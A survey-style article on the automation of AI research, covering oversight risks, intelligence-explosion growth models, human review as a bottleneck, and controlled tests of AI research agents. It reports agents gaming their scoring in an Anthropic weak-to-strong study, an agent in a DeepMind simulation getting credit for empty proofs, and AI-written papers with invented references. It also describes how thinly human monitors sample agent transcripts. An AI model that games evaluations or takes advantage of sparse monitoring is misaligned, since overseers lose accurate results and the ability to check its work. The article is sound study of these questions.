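# Automation of AI research and the risk that people fall behind the pace of science

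## What it would mean for people to fall behind automated research

Automated research is research in which AI systems do work that scientists and engineers used to do. It has gone furthest inside the companies that build AI, where AI now writes most of the code. Staff there give tasks to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. An agent takes a goal, plans steps towards it, uses a computer to carry them out and adjusts to the results. When AI systems take over some or all of the work of AI research and development, it is usually called AI R&D automation. Experts disagree about whether it could make research advance faster than people can follow.

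Most of the concern is about human oversight, meaning people's ability to inspect and judge research, and to correct or stop it in time to matter. Timing matters because if a reviewer finds a flaw in a model after the company has used it to build the next one, the new model may already have inherited the flaw. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, describes two ways automation could weaken oversight. First, as AI does more of the work, the research process leaves behind less that people can read. Second, faster progress gives researchers, executives and governments less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. Competition makes both problems worse because companies that stop to read everything fall behind those that don't.

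### How much of research AI does

Research in most empirical sciences follows the same steps. Someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the data, checks that the result holds and tells other people. AI was first used in the middle of this sequence, for coding and running experiments, and has since spread to earlier and later steps.

People still make most of the choices in AI research. According to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities. AI agents are much better at running experiments than at designing them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which agents coped with the engineering but failed at choosing hypotheses and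 deciding what evidence would settle a question. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They also succeed at 79% of checks on the long computations that produce a model, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Companies use language models on a massive scale to check results, by grading answers and filtering training data, but people judge which findings to pursue. AI also helps with communication. New data scientists at Anthropic, another AI company, give its model Claude an entire codebase, and Claude explains how the parts depend on one another.

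OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An OpenAI employee quoted in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) similarly said that AI systems run the experiments and people direct them.

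Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share was below 1% in February 2026 and that no part of the measured work ran with full autonomy in August. It also reports that Claude itself did the rating, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with some care.

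### The feedback loop

AI research produces systems that can do AI research, whereas a better battery cannot design the next one. Suppose a company's AI agents find a way to train a model with half the computing power. The company can use the freed computing power to train a stronger model and run copies of it as better agents, which may find the next reduction sooner. AISI describes the same loop, in which improved AI systems can take on more of the research, and that research further improves the systems.

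Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. In its full form, it needs no human help. AI companies have not reached that point, and people still take part in the process, but each cycle leaves them somewhat less to do.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that machines could leave people behind to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines began to think "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The classic statement came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to its opening note, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual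 activities of any man, however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

Good saw promise as well as danger in an ultraintelligent machine. The paper's abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and Good thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good also wrote in the abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

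The weak point in Good's argument is the step from "better machines" to "explosion". A machine that can design a better machine might take a month or thirty years to do so, and the improvement might be large or trivial. If each round of progress takes more effort than the last, the loop can run for a long time without an explosion. Experiments also need computing power, which intelligence alone does not provide. Economists have built formal growth models of these possibilities, but the results depend on a few quantities that are hard to measure. Good also assumed a machine that is better than people at everything, whereas the loop now running in AI companies began with systems that are strong at some steps of research and poor at others.

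Salvaggio objects that a system that improves itself needs a measure of improvement that can stand in for human judgement. Tests provide one for code, but nobody has an equivalent for choosing a research question. Agents that are copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, so a closed loop of them could amplify its own habits. These problems are reasons to doubt that a loop with no people in it would work, at least with present methods. They are much weaker objections to a loop in which people set the direction and AI does the work, which could still move very fast.

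Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought these concerns were exaggerated. They compared AI research tools to earlier tools such as spreadsheets, which sped up work without causing runaway acceleration. Toner and colleagues nonetheless found broad agreement that runaway acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now, though participants disagreed widely about how likely it is.

Automating AI research would also affect other fields, because a model that is better at forming hypotheses, writing code and interpreting data can do those things for chemistry or medicine as well. Toner and colleagues list science and engineering, manufacturing, military strategy and cyber operations among the fields that a rapid expansion of AI capabilities could reach. The effects would probably spread faster in mathematics, which needs little beyond thought and computing, than in drug development,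 where trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

### Three ways of falling behind

People could lose touch with research in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Results may arrive faster than people can check them. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers at Google DeepMind put 100 AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Some agents copied the trick, while others reported it to the organisers, including one that sent a technical report proposing a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the trick was discovered, before people had read the complaints. People could have understood the cheating, but they were slower than the agents.

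Human attention is similarly scarce in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. Automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and pass the 50 or so most urgent to a person, according to 凤凰网. That is one in 2,000, a ratio that also appears in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a summary of AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Most of the flags may be false alarms, and a good ranking would put the serious cases among the 50, but people then depend on the ranking to find those cases.

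A result may also be correct without anyone understanding it. Suppose an agent tries ten thousand variations on a training recipe and returns one that cuts training costs by a tenth. Engineers can verify the saving by running the recipe again, but they do not understand the result until they can explain and contest it. Without an explanation, they cannot predict when the saving will disappear or tell whether the recipe has changed the model in a way nobody thought to measure. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already find it hard to understand fully what today's systems produce. Some philosophers would add that understanding is worth having for its own sake.

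Finally, people may stop choosing the research questions. An employee of a leading AI company told the 2025 workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a future model trains. That is more than one person could have written, and presumably more than one person could assess individually, so the tools determined much of what the next model would practise. No one gave up control on purpose, and the employee could have discarded the environments. But if people keep delegating work in this way, they could end up approving research agendas they did not set, even if they could check and follow every individual result.

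Faster automatic checking would reduce the backlog of unverified results but would not help anyone understand them. Better explanations would help with understanding, but they would not settle who decides what to study next.

### Chiang's story of the interpreters

Ted Chiang brought these concerns together in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page science fiction story that *Nature* published on 1 June 2000 (Chiang, 2000). Readers may know it better as "The Evolution of Human Science", the title he gave it in a 2002 collection (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*).

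The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now make all the discoveries. They share findings from mind to mind by "digital neural transfer", and the journals print second-hand translations that puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary humans. Without neural transfer, human scientists cannot fully grasp earlier results or use the new tools, so they drop out of research. Meanwhile, the metahumans keep improving the transfer and relying on it more, which shuts humans out further. The remaining human scientists interpret metahuman work by deciphering publications, taking devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and observing laboratories from a distance. Some use a portable neutrino detector, also a metahuman device, without knowing how it works.

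The story is fiction, not evidence about AI, and its setting is gentler than the one debated in 2026. Its metahumans aren't competing with anyone, the economy is one of abundance, and nobody worries about control. But the story does suggest how people could fall behind. Its scientists do so partly because the researchers ahead of them stop using human language. Similarly, in some current experiments, AI models pass each other internal states instead of text. The editorial also suggests that humans could still be useful, since they might notice applications that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let an ordinary adult gradually catch up.

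The subtitle in *Nature* calls these humans "metascientists". Metascience usually means the empirical study of how science is done, what it produces and what would improve it. Metascientists count retractions, repeat published experiments and test whether other ways of awarding grants lead to better work. If AI systems come to do most research, the same methods could help find where a person's time makes the most difference.

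### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence can tell us whether people are falling behind. Economic models work out what follows from stated assumptions and identify the quantities that matter most, but researchers still have to measure those quantities. Controlled tests give AI systems and people comparable tasks under known conditions, but the tasks usually need answers that someone can mark, and Salvaggio points out that recent training methods make models strongest at such tasks.

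Company records cover real work on a larger scale than any outside experiment can, but companies choose what to release, and much of what they count is activity. ai-monitor reports that by late November 2026 the average OpenAI researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. When the figure was 3.1, Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected that it measures how long agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI concedes much of this, saying that research has many possible bottlenecks and that it does not expect overall progress to keep pace with such metrics.

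Experiments on communication between models can show whether an exchange without text works and what it saves, but not whether companies will adopt it. Studies of the scientific literature cover millions of papers across many fields, but they lag behind events and cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same years. Individual cases, such as a proof that experts took years to absorb, show that a problem can occur, but not how often.

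Interviews and forecasts record what well-informed people expect, including people who have seen unpublished work. They also show how much those people disagree, and more data may not resolve the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that optimists and sceptics about rapid automation start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups can look at the same new result and keep their forecasts.

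## Economic models of how fast automated research could accelerate

Good's argument did not establish that a machine able to design a better machine would cause an intelligence explosion. Economists try to work out whether it would by modeling how research effort affects progress. AI systems that do research add to the supply of effort, but each improvement tends to take more effort than the one before. Progress speeds up if the supply of effort grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

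In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Like most researchers on the subject, they focus on software and hold the supply of chips fixed. A company can deploy better software almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

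### The basic model

Economic models of automated research usually start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple model of this kind for AI research. The input is research effort, which economists count in researchers or their equivalent. The output is software efficiency, meaning how much a fixed amount of computing power can achieve. Software efficiency doubles if engineers find a way to reach the same performance with half the computing power.

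The returns to research effort, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where cumulative effort means all the research done so far. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the cumulative effort to double efficiency.

When people do the research, research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, the researchers are copies of an AI system. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the workforce does twice as much research each month.

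These two relationships determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so it does the same work in half the time. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.89 at r = 1.2, so progress accelerates, and about 1.35 at r = 0.7, so progress slows.

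The table shows this over ten doublings, which together make software about a thousand times more efficient. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent doubling time of training efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
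| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1 week | 1.3 years |

A burst of progress is possible even if r is low, because full automation would also suddenly enlarge the workforce, an effect the table leaves out. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands. That increase would raise the pace of research at any value of r, and r would then determine whether the pace kept rising.

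The rule also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any moment. Jones's model represents this relationship with a separate quantity, λ, and uses β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, so that r = λ/β. Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last and the pace of progress ten times faster after about 17 months. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the progress. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimates behind these figures in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), call that unrealistic. If λ is set to 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

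### How large r is

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with the average rate at which software became more efficient. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. An earlier group of researchers found 0.83 for chess programs, whose progress is easier to track. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes that figure in a comparison and gives its own central estimate of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

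Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, a design feature that came largely out of computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved these models. If research effort grew more slowly in the uncounted fields than in the counted ones, the true r is higher than the estimate. Estimates of r also tend to leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

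Other errors have the opposite effect. Companies were buying far more computing power in the same years, and some inventions are worthwhile only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would find fewer improvements of that kind, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

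Whether automated research is predicted to fade or explode can depend on how growth in software efficiency is measured. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives an r of exactly 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they collect range from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to 10 times a year, when every kind of software improvement is counted. With the same growth in effort, the low estimate gives an r of 0.37, which implies a fading process, and the high one gives 2.1, which implies an explosive one.

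The papers that find r close to 1 confirm one another less strongly than it might seem, because several share authors and most use data from one research group, Epoch AI. It seems that r could lie on either side of 1, and that nobody has yet measured it well enough to say which.

### Computing power for experiments

The basic model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If chips are scarce, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

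How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists usually build it into a constant-elasticity production function:

research output = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is above 1, research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance because better researchers choose better experiments. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps output, however many researchers there are.

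That ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that with ρ at −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the ceiling to a twofold speed-up. A thirtyfold speed-up would still be far beyond anything people have had to supervise, so the milder bottleneck would offer little reassurance.

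Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee, so the elasticity can be inferred from the size of the response. Whitfill and Wu analysed their 27 yearly observations in two ways.

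The first estimate uses raw computing power. Computing power per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If this estimate is right, chips and researchers can easily replace each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

They then counted experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power, as they would if people could not replace the experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which the theory does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers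 without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

The two answers come from the same weak spending records and differ only in what counts as the input. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments. It also fits poorly with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs about 10%. The definitions may not match exactly, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely much on either elasticity.

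Forethought's reply to the whole objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if experiments can stay small, but the gain disappears if they have to grow in step with the largest models, because the same algorithms also raise the scale at which a result has to hold. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already make some predictions from very small runs, but Chan and colleagues found too little data to judge the method's limits.

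Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. Extra labour always helps in this case, but its effect is multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on people. They estimate that about two-thirds of spending goes on computing power, which leaves one-third for people, so every estimate of r is divided by three and falls below 1. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. This would be expensive, but it would be a more direct test than old spending records.

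### What the 2026 models add

Most of the earlier models begin when AI takes over all AI research. The 2026 models describe the period before that, when AI does some tasks and people do the rest.

Tadepalli separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. The basic model merges the two. One odd consequence is that, in that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

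In this model, an explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do come to dominate the time and cost of research, which economists call the Baumol effect. If AI only becomes more capable, the same computing power is spread over more tasks and the workforce never grows. Progress can still accelerate if people keep some tasks forever, as long as their share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

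Tadepalli estimated how fast the work left to humans shrinks using the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would transfer about 60% of the remaining human work to AI.

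Both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. This share depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out experiments and training runs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

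The capability estimate has a weakness that cannot be seen in the simulations. Tadepalli sorts tasks by length, so AI takes over the short ones first. But choosing a hypothesis may take a scientist only an afternoon, and agents failed at this in the test Salvaggio describes. If the tasks that resist automation are hard for reasons other than length, a longer time horizon is weak evidence of how many remain.

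Cunningham and colleagues ask, without listing tasks, whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. A better algorithm makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its three links, and acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1.

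They had estimates for two of the links, so they calculated how strong the third would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Each extra point would need to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The gain so far is about 9% a point, even on a generous reading of reports from Anthropic's engineers, so the loop does not yet sustain itself.

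That conclusion is less secure than the two percentages make it seem. The 15% threshold assumes an r of 1. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass it. If research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold rises. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

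An acceleration might also be partial or brief. It might be limited to easily tested work, such as optimising code, or AI might speed up only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces one's use to almost zero. The other still uses its half, so training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a burst of progress that stalls until AI can also improve the slower part.

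### Large workforces, data and time

The models also assume that a very large workforce can contribute immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones model, taken literally, allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative model in which the existing level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. This is more realistic, but its quantities are even harder to estimate. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues note that models that only count researchers may miss the value of better ones, since one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

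The basic model also leaves out data as an input. Sceptics argue that AI would need millions of examples of each kind of work, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that automated researchers would first invent algorithms that need far less data. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that this is circular, because AI systems need data to master research in the first place. His objection is strongest for judgement and choice of problems, which leave few worked examples to learn from, and weaker for coding, where AI can generate its own practice problems and test the answers.

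The basic model assumes that better software adds to the workforce immediately. With r fixed at 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years, which nobody expects to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that whether progress becomes infinite depends on the "generation time", the time each round of improvement takes. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and progress never becomes infinite, although it can still grow faster than exponentially.

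Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the research loop, continue for a while at a steady but much higher rate of growth, and then level off. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which seems to set a minimum time between generations, though developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. This would help those responsible for oversight know how long they have to review a system before it starts to shape the next one.

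### Human review as the slow step

Human review can limit the speed of research, as can a process that AI fails to improve. This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so the rest limits the total gain.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 10 of which are human review. If AI makes the other 90 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5. The project is then 6.9 times faster, and review takes up 69% of its time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 days of review would remain, so the project could be at most 10 times faster unless people shortened or dropped the review.

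Automation gives a company more reason to shorten review. Before automation, halving the review would have saved 5 days out of 100. Now it saves 5 days out of 14.5, or about a third of the project, while making the AI twice as fast again would save only 2.25 days. A company that skips review finishes in 4.5 days and completes three projects in the time a careful competitor needs for one. Managers can value review as much as before and still come under pressure to cut it, because it has become the longest item on the schedule.

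Research and review can overlap, with agents starting a new project while people check the last one, so the company's output need not wait. But the company would then need twenty times as many reviewers for each group of researchers. In the original schedule, each group finished its part of a project every 90 days, and one review team could keep up with nine groups. When a group finishes every 4.5 days, it needs more than two review teams to itself. Hiring reviewers also doesn't help a project that builds on the previous result, because that project has to wait for the review or go ahead on unchecked work.

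Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can substitute for the slow step. Tadepalli's model gives the same tenfold limit when people must do a tenth of the tasks and no other work can substitute for theirs. At his central elasticity of 0.61, the limit rises to about 370-fold, because extra AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. If the human tasks are review, however, this substitution means checking less. At that limit, people would spend about one thirty-seventh as much time reviewing each unit of research as they did before.

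## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

How long human review remains the slow step depends on which parts of research AI can take over. Controlled tests provide the most direct evidence, and their results vary greatly by task. Agents have beaten people by a wide margin at some tasks where the goal is to raise a given score, but they have mostly failed when they had to decide for themselves what would answer the question.

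### Tasks with a score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

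The 52-fold gain partly reflects how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The human figure covers at most a working day, so it isn't the most a person could achieve. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is more informative because both models took the same test.

Models have also become good at reproducing published research. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets a paper's code and data and must reproduce the paper's results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

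People had already designed the experiment in both tests, but in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents design their own. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This problem matters for AI safety because people, represented here by the weak model, may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

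The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when it trains on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's judgements recovers half the gap.

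Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of questions about which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings and code with one another.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage because they worked for 800 hours between them, far longer than two people can work in a week, and because Anthropic measures their progress from the point the researchers had reached. People also chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas and finished with a lower score.

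The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. An agent could find a correct answer by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Another trick was to train many versions of a model from different random starting points and keep the one that happened to score best. On coding problems, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

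Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of problems. One worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. They also applied a leading method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, because they had tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. Even so, nobody has yet shown that the agents' success on small models carries over to the models companies sell.

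A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made cheating harder. The researchers asked agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, and a monitoring model rejected any code that did not match the paper. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one test for each fault secret. Models trained with the agents' top-ranked methods did better than the untrained model on the secret test for all ten faults, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

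Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

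In the same study, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Both groups had read the same survey of earlier human research, so they still drew on human ideas, but they did not need a person to pick one for them.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next, and these decisions are rarely scored. Anthropic tested models on such decisions using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time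 and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose only moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. If two researchers were equally good and were compared only at moments when the first had made a mistake, the second would usually look better, because people seldom make the same mistake at the same moment.

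Anthropic acknowledges the problem and repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two groups, the researchers would have to choose poorly about 68% of the time for Mythos Preview to match them overall. This figure is rough because many real decisions fall between the two groups and the judge knew how each session had ended. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress because both models were tested on the same moments.

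### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

A more ambitious test is to let AI carry out a whole project. Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) reviewed more than 50 systems in *A Survey of AI Scientists* and found that most were good at only two or three of the six stages from reading the literature to producing a finished paper. The AI Scientist, a system co-developed by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, attempts all six. It starts from a broad topic, proposes ideas, discards those that are not new, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

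According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Clune's team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, with the organisers' prior agreement. Reviewers accepted one, and the team withdrew all three afterwards. Clune estimates that the system can produce a passable paper for about $140, and it takes no more than 15 hours.

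The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. Three papers of average quality would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, so one acceptance shows only that the AI Scientist's papers were not far below the usual standard. Clune thought they were "okay but not great". Their faults included invented references, duplicated figures and a lack of rigour.

Peer review is a weak test even at more selective venues. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. AI-written papers are also cheap enough that a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances, although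 Clune's team disclosed its rejections.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues devised a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They take the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's attempt. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

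One controlled test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike what it has processed before. For each paper's research question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

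The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas.

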